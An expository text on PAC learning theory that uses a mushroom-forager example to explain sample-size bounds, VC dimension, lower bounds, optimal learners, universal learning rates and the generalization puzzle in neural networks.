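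It matters just as much that the examples and the later cases come from the same distribution. Suppose a wood has no mild, spotted mushrooms, so that the strict and lenient rules both fit every possible sample from it. In a meadow where every mushroom is mild and spotted, one rule is always right and the other always wrong, and a million examples from the wood would not help the forager choose between them. Servedio compares this to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. A smaller change in the distribution raises the error less. If no kind of mushroom is more than three times as common in another meadow as in the wood, a rule with an error of 5 per cent in the wood has an error of at most 15 per cent in that meadow.

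The examples have to be independent, but they don't strictly need to be identically distributed. An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* extends the finite-class bound to independent examples drawn from different distributions, with error measured on the average of those distributions. The forager could pick one mushroom from each of 500 woods, as long as the mushroom for supper comes from one of those woods, chosen at random.

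Because PAC learning measures error by how often cases occur, the guarantee also puts almost no limit on errors in very rare cases. Valiant concluded from this that two people who have learned the same concept need to agree only about natural inputs, so thought experiments about unnatural ones "may be meaningless activities". That is a bold conclusion to draw from a definition, since someone may have good reason to care about a case that the training distribution makes very unlikely.

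All four parts are necessary, but learning is possible mainly because of the restricted class and the shared distribution. The worst-case no-free-lunch theorem showed that tolerating a small ε and δ is not enough by itself. The restricted class lets labels on some instances count as evidence about others, and the shared distribution makes success on the sample relevant to the next mushroom. These are assumptions about the world, and collecting more examples does not make them true. The forager can use fresh examples to discover that every rule in the class does badly, but not to discover that tomorrow's mushrooms will come from a different distribution.

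### Short descriptions in place of a small class

The finite-class bound depends on how many rules there are, and one way to have few rules is to consider only those with short descriptions. Suppose that we write each rule as a string of 0s and 1s, using a code in which no description is the beginning of another. Then at most 2ᵇ rules have descriptions of *b* bits or fewer, and the bound becomes

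*m* ≥ (*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

At ε = δ = 0.05, each extra bit of description length requires about 14 more examples, and 1,447 examples are enough for rules with descriptions of up to 100 bits. If the learner finds such a rule that fits all the examples, the guarantee applies even if the target function has no short description. The assumption that the target is in the class only ensures that such a rule exists.

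Blumer and colleagues used this idea in *Occam's razor* (1987) to connect learning with compression. They proved that a polynomial-time method is a learner in Valiant's sense if it always finds a nearly shortest rule consistent with the observations. The title refers to the maxim that we should prefer simpler explanations, which is usually credited to the fourteenth-century logician William of Ockham.

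The rule may get longer as the sample grows, if it grows slowly enough. In *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of their textbook on learning theory, Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani let the length grow in proportion to *m* to the power β, for some β below 1. The number of examples required then grows roughly as 1/ε to the power 1/(1 − β), which is the square of 1/ε if β is 0.5 and its tenth power if β is 0.9. Memorising the examples never qualifies. Storing 20 features and a label takes 21 bits per example, but at ε = 0.05 the bound allows only about one bit for every 14 examples.

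The advantage is greatest when the target is simple but the number of features is large. Suppose the forager records 1,000 features and edibility depends on a conjunction of three conditions. The bound is 22,033 examples for all conjunctions, but only 481 for conjunctions of at most three conditions. Finding the shortest conjunction that fits can be computationally hard, but one that is nearly as short will do. Kearns and Vazirani first run the elimination algorithm. From the conditions that survive, they repeatedly pick the one that excludes the most remaining poisonous mushrooms, until all of them are excluded. If the target has *s* conditions, the resulting rule has at most about *s* ln *m* conditions. Fewer than 4,000 examples are then enough for the forager.

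Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt showed a partial converse, that under certain conditions a class with a polynomial-time PAC learner also has a method for compressing samples this way. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) extends their result to the more common definitions of polynomial-time learning.

A version of the bound in *Understanding Machine Learning* covers every rule in the code at once, including those that make mistakes on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, each rule satisfies

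error ≤ training error + √((length in bits + ln(2/δ)) / 2*m*).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 7 percentage points for a 100-bit rule and 22 for a 1,000-bit rule. If the two rules fit the data equally well, the shorter one has the better guarantee.

*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) argues that this result does not prove Occam's razor. According to *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, the original papers and the textbooks could easily give the impression that it does, at least for noiseless i.i.d. samples. One problem is that length depends on the code. As *Understanding Machine Learning* observes, we could give one rule a description of 3 bits and another a description of 100,000, and then design a different code that reverses the order. Either code gives a valid bound if we choose it before seeing the data. The descriptions also don't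 need to be short. If we fix in advance a list of 2¹⁰⁰ programs that are each a million bits long, 1,447 examples are still enough, because the proof depends only on the number of rules. Sterkenburg therefore defends a preference for simple classes over complex ones, rather than for simple rules, and only as far as our prior knowledge allows.

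## VC dimension and the samples that learning requires

The finite-class bound depends on the number of rules, so it does not apply to infinite classes. Suppose a mushroom is poisonous exactly when its cap is narrower than some width, which a forager has to learn. Every possible width gives a different rule, so the class is infinite. The forager can still learn easily by picking any cut-off between the widest poisonous cap and the narrowest edible cap in the sample.

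*Understanding Machine Learning* contains a short proof that this works. The proof uses two strips of widths, one on each side of the true cut-off, that each account for a fraction ε of the mushrooms. If the sample includes a mushroom from each strip, the forager's cut-off falls inside one of the strips, and the error is at most ε. The sample misses a given strip with probability at most exp(−ε*m*), so it misses at least one of them with probability at most 2 exp(−ε*m*). This bound falls to δ once *m* reaches ln(2/δ)/ε. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 74 examples, the same number that the finite-class bound gives for a class of two rules.

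The number of different ways a class's rules can label a given set of instances is therefore a better measure of the class than the number of rules it contains.

### Shattering

A class *shatters* a set of instances if its rules can produce every possible labelling of them. The *VC dimension* of the class, written *d*, is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinite if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. The initials stand for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who introduced the idea in 1971.

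The forager's eight rules that depend on at most one of three features have dimension 3. Consider three mushrooms, one with only spots, one with only a ring, and one with only a pungent smell. They can be labeled in eight ways, and each rule produces a different one, so the class shatters the set. Suppose the forager learns that the spotted mushroom is poisonous and the ringed one is edible. If the rule is that spotted mushrooms are poisonous, the pungent one is edible. If the rule is that mushrooms without a ring are poisonous, the pungent one is poisonous. Both rules fit the two labels, so those labels give no information about the third. On any set that the class shatters, the forager is in the same position as with the original mushroom table, even though the class excludes almost all of the 256 possible rules.

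To prove that a class has VC dimension *d*, we have to find one set of *d* instances that it shatters and show that it shatters no set of *d* + 1.

Thresholds, the cut-off rules for cap width, can label a single cap either poisonous or edible. But given two caps of different widths, no such rule labels the wider one poisonous and the narrower one edible, so the VC dimension is 1.

**Intervals.** Suppose instead that a mushroom is edible when its cap width lies between two limits. Rules of this form can label two caps in all four ways. With three caps, no interval can include the narrowest and the widest but leave out the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

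**Half-spaces.** The forager now takes *n* measurements of a mushroom, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and accepts the mushroom if the total exceeds a threshold. With two measurements, the boundary between accepted and rejected mushrooms is a straight line. For any *n*, the accepted region is called a half-space, and the class of half-spaces has VC dimension *n* + 1.

The VC dimension is at least *n* + 1 because weights and a threshold can produce every labelling of a set containing one instance with all measurements equal to 0 and *n* instances that each have a different measurement equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. If the all-zero instance should be rejected, a threshold of 0.5 works, with a weight of 1 on each measurement whose instance should be accepted and 0 on the others. If the all-zero instance should be accepted, a threshold of −0.5 works, with a weight of 0 on each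 measurement whose instance should be accepted and −1 on the others. Larger sets fail because, by a theorem of Johann Radon, any *n* + 2 points can be divided into two groups that span overlapping regions, and no flat boundary can separate such groups. Four points in a plane, for example, either form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross or have one point inside the triangle made by the other three.

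A class of rules with a single adjustable parameter can have infinite VC dimension, although the dimension equals the number of parameters in the previous examples. The textbook's example is the class of rules that accept a number *x* if sin(θ*x*) is positive and reject it otherwise, where θ is the parameter.

We can show this with the instances 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. We start with θ/π = 1, then add 10 to reject 0.1, 100 to reject 0.01, 1,000 to reject 0.001, and continue the pattern. To accept 0.1 and 0.001 but reject 0.01, we set θ = 101π. The three angles are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive. The same method produces any labelling of any number of these instances, because one real number can have as many digits as we like and each digit can store a label.

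| Class | Numbers that specify a rule | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals on a line | 2 | 2 |
| Unions of at most *s* intervals | 2*s* | 2*s* |
| Half-spaces in *n* dimensions | *n* + 1 | *n* + 1 |
| Sine waves | 1 | infinite |

For a finite class, the dimension is at most log₂ |*H*|, since shattering *d* instances requires 2ᵈ rules. It can be much smaller. A class of a million threshold rules, one for each possible width, has dimension 1, although log₂ of a million is about 20.

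### Why a finite dimension is enough

A class of dimension *d* can label some set of *d* instances in every possible way. On larger sets, the number of labellings it can produce grows much more slowly than the number that exist. This is the *Sauer lemma*, which Norbert Sauer, Saharon Shelah and Micha Perles discovered independently. On any *m* instances, a class of dimension *d* produces at most

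C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *d*)

labellings, where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the *m* instances. For *m* > *d* + 1, this sum is at most (e*m*/*d*)ᵈ, a polynomial in *m*. Intervals meet the bound exactly. They can label ten caps of different widths in 56 of the 1,024 possible ways, and a hundred caps in 5,051 of about 10³⁰ ways.

The proof uses induction on the size of the set and establishes a stronger result. On any set of instances, the class produces at most as many labellings as there are subsets that it shatters, including the empty subset. The lemma follows because the class shatters no subset with more than *d* members.

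1. Set one instance *x* aside. Each labelling of the remaining instances extends to the full set with one label for *x* or with both. So the number of labellings of the full set is the number of labellings of the rest, plus the number of those that occur with both labels for *x*.
2. By the induction hypothesis, the number of labellings of the rest is at most the number of shattered subsets that leave out *x*.
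3. Now consider only the labellings that occur with both labels for *x*. By the same hypothesis, there are at most as many of them as there are subsets *B* that they shatter. For each such *B*, the class also shatters *B* together with *x*, so this number is at most the number of shattered subsets that contain *x*.
4. Adding the two gives the result.

The lemma allows the finite-class argument to extend to infinite classes. By the law of large numbers, the training error of any single rule approaches its true error as the sample grows. A learner needs a stronger guarantee because it picks its rule after seeing the data and could pick one of the few whose training error is misleading. A class has *uniform convergence* if, for any ε and δ, there is a sample size at which, whatever the distribution, the training errors of all its rules are simultaneously within ε of their true errors with probability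 at least 1 − δ. Sterkenburg borrows the phrase "what you see is what you get" for samples in which all the training errors are this close.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved uniform convergence for classes of finite dimension by imagining a second sample of *m* examples.

1. If a rule's training error is far from its true error, its error on the second sample will probably also be far from its training error. So it is enough to show that no rule is likely to do much better on one sample than on the other.
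2. Only the 2*m* instances in the two samples matter for this comparison. However many rules the class contains, they produce a limited number of labellings of these instances.
3. All the examples come independently from the same distribution. We can therefore pair them up and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into which sample. For any one labelling, the chance that the coin tosses put many more mistakes in one sample than in the other falls exponentially with *m*.
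4. By the union bound, the chance that this happens for any labelling is at most the number of labellings times this exponentially small probability. The number of labellings grows only polynomially, so the product goes to zero.

Step 4 fails if the dimension is infinite, because there can then be 2 to the power 2*m* labellings, and this growth cancels the exponential decrease.

### The fundamental theorem

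Together with the no-free-lunch argument, these results give what the textbook calls the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. For a class of rules with two labels, the following conditions are equivalent:

- the class has finite VC dimension;
- it has uniform convergence;
- it is PAC learnable in the realizable sense;
- it is PAC learnable in the agnostic sense;
- a learner succeeds, in either sense, by returning any rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

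The theorem assumes a technical condition that excludes some pathological infinite classes. Under that condition, if any method learns a class, picking a rule from the class that best fits the data does too, although finding such a rule may take a very long time.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved the equivalence between finite dimension and learnability in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), along with an explicit sample size. In the realizable case, any rule in the class that fits the whole sample will do if *m* is at least the larger of

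(4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8*d*/ε) log₂(13/ε).

For the cap-width thresholds at ε = δ = 0.05, this formula gives 1,284 examples, compared with 74 from the direct argument. The number is larger because the formula covers every class of dimension 1.

The formula can still give a smaller bound than counting rules does. Suppose the forager records 1,000 yes-or-no features and uses weighted sums, so that *d* = 1,001. Blumer and colleagues cite a result that *n* features allow at least 2 to the power *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different rules of this kind. At ε = δ = 0.01, the finite-class bound is therefore at least 34.6 million examples, while the bound based on dimension is about 8.3 million.

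The theorem also rules out PAC learning for any class of infinite dimension. The worst-case no-free-lunch proof uses 2*m* instances that the target function can label in any way. If a class shatters a set of that size, it contains a function for every labeling of the set, so the proof still holds when the target must belong to the class. A class of infinite dimension shatters such a set for every *m*, so no sample size is enough for all distributions and targets.

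Suppose the edible mushrooms are those whose cap widths fall in finitely many separate ranges. If the forager knows that there are at most *s* ranges, the VC dimension is 2*s* and the class is learnable. With no limit on the number of ranges, the dimension is infinite. The forager may still do well if there are few ranges, but cannot say in advance how many examples will be enough.

The equivalence is specific to rules that assign one of two labels and are judged by their error. The textbook reports a similar theorem for some problems of predicting a number. But in other tasks, learning is possible without uniform convergence, or picking a best-fitting rule fails and a different method succeeds.

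### A lower bound for every learner

Finite VC dimension guarantees that some sample size is enough. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1989) refines the no-free-lunch construction to find out how small that size can be. The proof can be read as an adversary's strategy for making the learner fail. The adversary makes one instance in a shattered set very common and spreads the remaining probability thinly over the others, so that most of the sample is wasted on the common instance.

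1. Take *d* instances that the class shatters. Give one of them probability 1 − 8ε, and divide the remaining 8ε equally among the other *d* − 1, the rare instances.
2. Toss a fair coin for the label of each rare instance. Because the class shatters the set, it contains a rule that fits the result, whatever it is.
3. Suppose that the sample includes at most half of the rare instances. As in the no-free-lunch proof, the learner gets half of the others wrong on average. That is at least a quarter of all the rare instances, so the average error is at least 8ε/4 = 2ε.
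4. Assume that the learner always labels the common instance correctly. Its error is then never above 8ε. An error that averages at least 2ε and never exceeds 8ε must be above ε with probability at least 1/7. By the same averaging step as in that proof, this holds for at least one particular labelling, which the adversary makes the target.
5. With (*d* − 1)/(32ε) examples, the sample contains (*d* − 1)/4 draws of rare instances on average. To cover more than half of the rare instances, it would need more than twice as many. The probability of that is at most exp(−(*d* − 1)/12), which is below 0.93 even when *d* = 2. So with probability above 0.07 the sample covers at most half of them, and the learner's overall chance of failure is above 0.07 × 1/7 = 0.01.

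The conclusion is that if *d* ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, every learner needs at least

*m* ≥ (*d* − 1)/(32ε)

examples. For the forager with 1,000 features and weighted sums, *d* = 1,001. At ε = 0.01, the bound is 1,000/0.32 = 3,125 examples.

In this case the adversary can use the 1,001 kinds of mushroom that have either no features or one. The featureless kind makes up 92 per cent of the mushrooms in the wood, and each of the others makes up 0.008 per cent. A sample of 3,125 mushrooms contains about 250 with a feature, which include about 221 of the 1,000 rare kinds. The forager has to guess the labels of the other 779. Guessing wrong on half of them produces an error of about 3.1 per cent, three times what the forager was willing to tolerate.

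A separate bound covers the dependence on δ. Blumer and colleagues considered two rules that, like the forager's strict and lenient rules, differ only on one kind of instance, here of probability ε. They showed that for ε < 1/2 every learner needs at least ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, unless the class consists of a single rule or of two exact opposites. For ε = δ = 0.01, that is 456 examples. In the forager's case this becomes the larger of the two bounds only when δ is below about one in 50 trillion, so dimension is much more expensive than confidence. Together, the two bounds show that the required sample is at least of order

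(*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε.

"Of order" means up to a constant factor that does not depend on the class, ε or δ.

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues stress that no amount of computing power can overcome the bound, because the sample does not contain the missing labels. The bound also holds if the learner makes random choices or returns a rule from outside the class. The adversary's distribution does not depend on the learner, so the forager would do no better knowing exactly how common each kind of mushroom is. Valiant's oracle could help, because the forager could ask it about each of the 1,001 kinds once.

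But the bound is for the worst case, meaning that any learner that uses fewer examples will fail for some target in the class and some distribution of examples. Learning in an actual wood may be much easier than in the worst case, and how much this helps in practice is a separate question.

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues did not seriously try to optimise the number 32. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved the coefficient by a factor of 8/3, which raises the forager's minimum from 3,125 to about 8,333 examples. If we ask for an average error below ε, instead of an error that is probably below ε, a related argument by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth gives a minimum of (*d* − 1)/(2eε), or about 18,400 examples.

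### Learners that match the bound

The upper bound of Blumer and colleagues grows as *d* ln(1/ε)/ε and the lower bound as *d*/ε. Removing the extra logarithm took until 2015, partly because some learners do need the larger number of examples. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed that, for every *d*, there is a class in which a learner can fit every sample perfectly and still require on the order of *d* ln(1/ε)/ε examples.

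An example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 500 equally common kinds of mushroom, and a forager considers every rule that marks at most ten of them as poisonous. This class of rules has VC dimension 10. None of the kinds is poisonous, but the forager always marks ten kinds that have not yet turned up, or all the unseen kinds if fewer than ten remain. With ten kinds marked, the rule fits the sample and has an error of 2 per cent. To bring the error down to 1 per cent, the forager has to see all but five of the 500 kinds, which takes about 500 × ln 100 ≈ 2,300 draws. A more sensible forager marks only kinds that the laboratory has found to be poisonous. Even if ten kinds are poisonous, about 350 draws are enough to see half of them, which leaves an error of 1 per cent.

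It is not obvious what "sensible" should mean for an arbitrary class. In 2015 Hans Simon proposed taking a majority vote among rules trained on separate samples. Suppose one rule misclassifies 5 per cent of mushrooms. About 5 per cent of a fresh sample will then fall in the region where it is wrong. A second rule that fits the fresh sample matches the correct labels there, so it is unlikely to be wrong about much of that region. The two rules are therefore rarely wrong about the same mushrooms, even though each may have a fairly high error.

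Simon's bound still contained a factor that grew extremely slowly. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it by letting the training samples overlap, so that each rule learns from more of the data. The method sets aside part of the sample and divides the rest into three portions. It then calls itself three times on the part it set aside. Every rule a call produces also trains on two of the three portions, and each call leaves out a different one. The majority vote from one call is therefore independent of the portion it left out, while every rule from the other two calls fits that portion, as Simon's argument requires. Hanneke proved that on the order of (*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for every class of finite dimension, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

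Hanneke's learner trains many rules, and later researchers looked for simpler learners. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) describes Warmuth's conjecture that an older method, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, was optimal. The algorithm is not always optimal, but researchers built optimal learners from it. In *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, Larsen (2022) proved that bagging, a method taught in most introductory courses, is also optimal. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains rules on random subsamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Larsen showed that the number of subsamples needs to grow only logarithmically. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) also limits the computation needed for training and prediction. Its learner forms many majority votes, picks one rule at random from each, and takes a vote of the chosen rules.

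The simplest learner of this kind divides the sample into three equal blocks, trains a rule that fits each block, and takes the majority vote of the three. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that this is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the vote is at most

10⁷ × (*d* + ln(1/δ))/*m*.

Their proof starts by noting that the vote is wrong only where at least two of the rules are wrong. For each instance *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a rule trained on one block gets *x* wrong. Since the blocks are independent, two given rules are both wrong about *x* with probability *p*(*x*)². Instances with a high *p*(*x*) have to be rare, because common ones would turn up in the block and the rule would fit them. More precisely, the proportion of instances with *p*(*x*) above *a* is at most of order *d* ln(e/*a*)/(*am*). To average *p*(*x*)²,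 we multiply this by 2*a* and integrate from 0 to 1. The factor *a* cancels, leaving a bound of order *d*/*m* without the extra logarithm. Most of the paper extends this calculation from the average to a guarantee that holds with high probability.

"Optimal" here describes how the bound depends on *d*, ε and δ, not its size. The results compare as follows for the forager with 1,000 features (*d* = 1,001) and ε = δ = 0.01.

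| Source | Learner | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ehrenfeucht and colleagues | any | at least 3,125 |
| Devroye and Lugosi | any | at least about 8,333 |
| Blumer and colleagues | any weighted sum that fits the sample | about 8.3 million are enough |
| Rawal and Zhivotovskiy | majority vote of three such rules | about 1 trillion are enough |

The optimal bound is more than 100,000 times weaker here than the older one with the extra logarithm, and it becomes stronger only when ε is smaller than 1/2^1,000,000. The constant of 10⁷ is probably due more to the proof than to the learner, but a forager who wanted a guarantee today would use the older formula. In the worst case, the forager needs somewhere between 8,333 and 8.3 million examples.

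### When no rule in the class is perfect

The smallest sample that suffices for agnostic learning is of order (*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε², and the textbook gives matching upper and lower bounds. At ε = 0.01, having ε² instead of ε in the denominator multiplies the requirement by 100, apart from constants. As with finite classes, the learner has to compare error rates, which is like deciding which way a coin is biased. If the coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, about 65 tosses are enough to decide correctly 95 per cent of the time, but if the choice is between 51 and 49 per cent, it takes about 6,800.

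A class may lack a perfect rule either because the labels are partly random or because they follow a fixed rule outside the class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies how much easier learning becomes in the second case. The answer depends on the *diameter* of the class, *K*, the largest number of instances on which two of its rules disagree.

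If the diameter is finite, the ε² becomes ε. The best earlier bound was of order *K*/ε. For a fixed δ, and ignoring logarithmic factors, Ben-David and colleagues reduced it to *K*^(1/3) *d*^(2/3)/ε and constructed classes for which no learner can do better. With *d* = 10 and *K* = 10,000, the bound falls from 10,000/ε to 100/ε. Their learner remembers every label in the sample and combines this with a best-fitting rule. Memorising has some value here because a label that follows a fixed rule will be the same when the example recurs, whereas the papayas' exact colour and softness never recurred.

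The learner still has to label instances it has not seen. To prove the lower bound, Ben-David and colleagues spread a small probability over many rare instances and label them by flipping slightly biased coins. The best rule in the class then has a small advantage that is hard to detect from the few rare instances in the sample. If the diameter is infinite, as it is for thresholds on a continuous measurement, the class still needs a number of examples of order at least ln(1/δ)/ε², even when labels are fixed.

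## How far the worst-case bounds apply

The adversary of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues defeats a forager with 3,125 examples by dividing 8 per cent of the mushrooms in the wood among 1,000 rare kinds. If the forager kept collecting in the same wood, the error would soon become tiny, because one example of each rare kind is enough to learn how to classify it. To defeat a larger sample, the adversary has to choose a different wood where the rare kinds are rarer.

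The table compares the two situations. The middle column gives the average error, in the original wood, of a forager who remembers every label and gets half of the unseen rare kinds wrong. The last column gives the error from the lower bound. For any learner, there is some wood in which it has at least a 1 per cent chance of exceeding this error.

| Examples | Original wood | Worst wood for this sample size |
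|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 3.1% | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 200,000 | less than 0.000001% | 0.016% |

The error in the original wood falls exponentially as the sample grows, while the worst-case error only halves when the sample doubles. Both columns are correct. A PAC guarantee fixes the sample size first and must then hold for every target function and distribution, so the worst case can be a different one at each sample size. Letting the sample size depend on the target and distribution gives a weaker guarantee that more classes can meet.

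| Guarantee | What the sample size may depend on | Classes that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| PAC | accuracy and confidence | those of finite VC dimension |
| Nonuniform | also the target function | those that a list of classes of finite VC dimension can cover |
| Universal | also the distribution | all, but some at no predictable speed |

### A sample size that depends on the target

The class of rules under which the edible cap widths fall in finitely many ranges is not PAC learnable, because the number of ranges has no limit. But it is the union of a sequence of PAC learnable classes, whose rules allow at most one range, at most two, and so on.

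Vapnik's method of *structural risk minimization* uses such a sequence. The forager divides the allowed chance of failure among the classes, for example giving the class with at most *s* ranges a share of δ/(*s*(*s* + 1)). These shares add up to δ, so by the union bound the guarantees for all the classes hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The forager then looks for the smallest number of ranges that fits the sample. With 8,000 mushrooms and δ = 0.05, the formula of Blumer and colleagues limits the error to about 5 per cent if three ranges are enough, and to about 13 per cent if ten are needed.

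If the labels are noisy, the learner instead minimizes the training error plus a penalty that grows with the dimension of the class, because training error is a less reliable guide to true error in a richer class. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that this preference for simpler classes does not assume that the world is simple.

The disadvantage is that the forager still cannot say in advance how many examples will be enough, and finds out how strong the guarantee is only after looking at the data.

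### Fixing the distribution first

A person who trains a learner usually has one source of data and can collect more of it. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, therefore ask how fast the error falls as the sample grows while the target and the distribution stay fixed. They cite experiments from the early 1990s in which error fell much faster than PAC theory predicts.

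In their definition, a class is learnable at a rate *R* if a single learner has an average error of at most *C* × *R*(*cm*) after *m* examples, for every distribution on which rules in the class can get arbitrarily close to zero error. The constants *C* and *c* may depend on the distribution. They proved that for any class of at least three rules, the best possible rate is always exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow.

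Suppose a mushroom is edible when its cap is at least a certain width, and the forager measures caps in whole millimetres. The forager accepts any cap at least as wide as the narrowest edible one tested so far. This rule makes no mistakes once the forager has tested a mushroom of the narrowest edible width found in the wood. The chance of missing that width falls exponentially with the number of draws. If 1 per cent of mushrooms have it, the chance is about 0.7 per cent after 500 draws and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

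If widths vary continuously, the narrowest edible cap in the sample is almost never exactly at the cut-off. The average error of the same method then falls at a linear rate, about 1/*m*, so doubling the sample halves it. For every learner there is some distribution on which the error falls no faster than this.

Now suppose that there are infinitely many kinds of mushroom, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and any set of them may be poisonous. Given enough examples, a forager who memorises labels will reach an error as low as desired in any wood. But if each kind *k* ≥ 2 makes up a share of the wood's mushrooms proportional to 1/(*k*(ln *k*)²), the error after *m* examples falls roughly as 1/ln *m*. Halving the error reached with a thousand examples then takes about a million examples. For any rate, however slow, there is a wood where the error falls more slowly.

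A class has an exponential rate exactly when an adversary has no way to keep the following game going forever. In each round, the adversary names an instance and the learner labels it. The learner wins once no rule in the class fits all the labels given so far. With whole-number widths, the learner can call the first cap edible, which leaves finitely many possible cut-offs, and then win in finitely many rounds. With continuous widths, the adversary can always name a width inside the remaining interval, so the game never ends. A version in which the adversary names *k* instances in round *k* distinguishes classes with a linear rate from those with an arbitrarily slow one.

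VC dimension does not determine the learning rate, since both kinds of cut-off rule have dimension 1. Some classes of infinite dimension even have exponential rates. Suppose that for every number *k* there is a mushroom family with *k* kinds, and that any of the kinds in one unknown family may be poisonous, while all other kinds are edible. The class shatters every family, so its dimension is infinite. But the forager can call everything edible until a poisonous mushroom turns up, and then only has to learn the labels of one finite family.

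These results explain how learning can go well where PAC theory gives no guarantee, but the forager cannot use them to decide when to stop collecting. The constants depend on the unknown distribution, so learning at an exponential rate could take a hundred examples or a trillion. The choice of learner also matters more than in PAC theory. Bousquet and colleagues describe a class that can be learned at an exponential rate, but on which some learners that always return a best-fitting rule are arbitrarily slow.

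*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) drops the assumption that rules in the class can come arbitrarily close to perfect. The excess error over the best rule in the class then falls exponentially for finite classes. For infinite classes it falls almost exponentially, faster than 1/√*m*, or arbitrarily slowly, depending on the same two games. The worst-case rate for a class of finite VC dimension is 1/√*m*, so fixing the distribution gives a faster rate here too.

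### VC bounds for neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on the result, and in the most common design it replaces negative results with zero. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of such a network with *W* weights and *L* layers is between

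*c* × *WL* log(*W*/*L*) and *C* × *WL* log *W*,

where *c* and *C* are constants. The lower bound uses the same trick as the sine-wave rules. The first layer stores labels in the binary digits of its weights, and the later layers read them out.

Large language models are networks that learn to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. For a model with a trillion weights and 100 layers, the formula gives a VC dimension of about 4 × 10¹⁵, ignoring constants. At 20 training tokens per weight, a standard ratio for making the best use of computing power, the model would train on 2 × 10¹³ tokens.

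For an error of 10 per cent, the lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues would require about 60 times that many examples, and the formula of Blumer and colleagues about 100,000 times that many. The comparison is rough, since a language model chooses among many tokens instead of two labels and contains some units that the theorem does not cover, but the gap is far too large for these details to close. Researchers call a bound *vacuous* if it guarantees nothing better than guessing, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that bounds based on VC dimension are often vacuous for large language models.

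### The random-label experiment

One possible reply is that although a network might be able to represent an enormous number of rules, training only ever finds a few simple ones, which would make the effective VC dimension small. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), with an experiment that shaped the debate for the following decade.

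They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. They replaced every training label with a random one, so there was no relationship between images and labels to learn, and trained standard networks with the same settings as before. They repeated the test on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. The table shows the results without the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting.

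| Images | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The CIFAR-10 network in the table had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for each training image. It also fitted images whose pixels were random noise. When only some of the labels were random, it still fitted every label, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

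The experiment shows that training can reach rules that fit random labels, so the effective class is not small. The gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The network, training method and number of images were the same in both runs, so a bound that depends only on the class and the sample size has to allow for a gap of 90 points and cannot explain the much smaller gap with true labels.

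Techniques that discourage overfitting do not resolve the puzzle. Adding two of them raised test accuracy on the true CIFAR-10 labels only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. On ImageNet, a network trained with two such techniques still fitted 91 per cent of the random labels.

All of this is consistent with VC theory, under which a learner can still do well on a particular distribution, such as photographs with correct labels. Researchers do not yet know what the successful cases have in common.

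### Bounds that depend on the rule found

A bound can distinguish the two runs if it depends on the rule that training produces and not only on the class. The *PAC-Bayes* framework provides such bounds. Before seeing the data, the theorist chooses a *prior*, which divides a total weight of 1 among the possible rules. The bound is looser for rules with less prior weight. If a rule with a description of *b* bits gets weight 2⁻ᵇ, the bound is slightly tighter than the earlier one for short descriptions, because each bit counts as only ln 2, or about 0.69.

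*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that the rule can be selected by any method. Only the rule's prior weight and its performance on the data matter.

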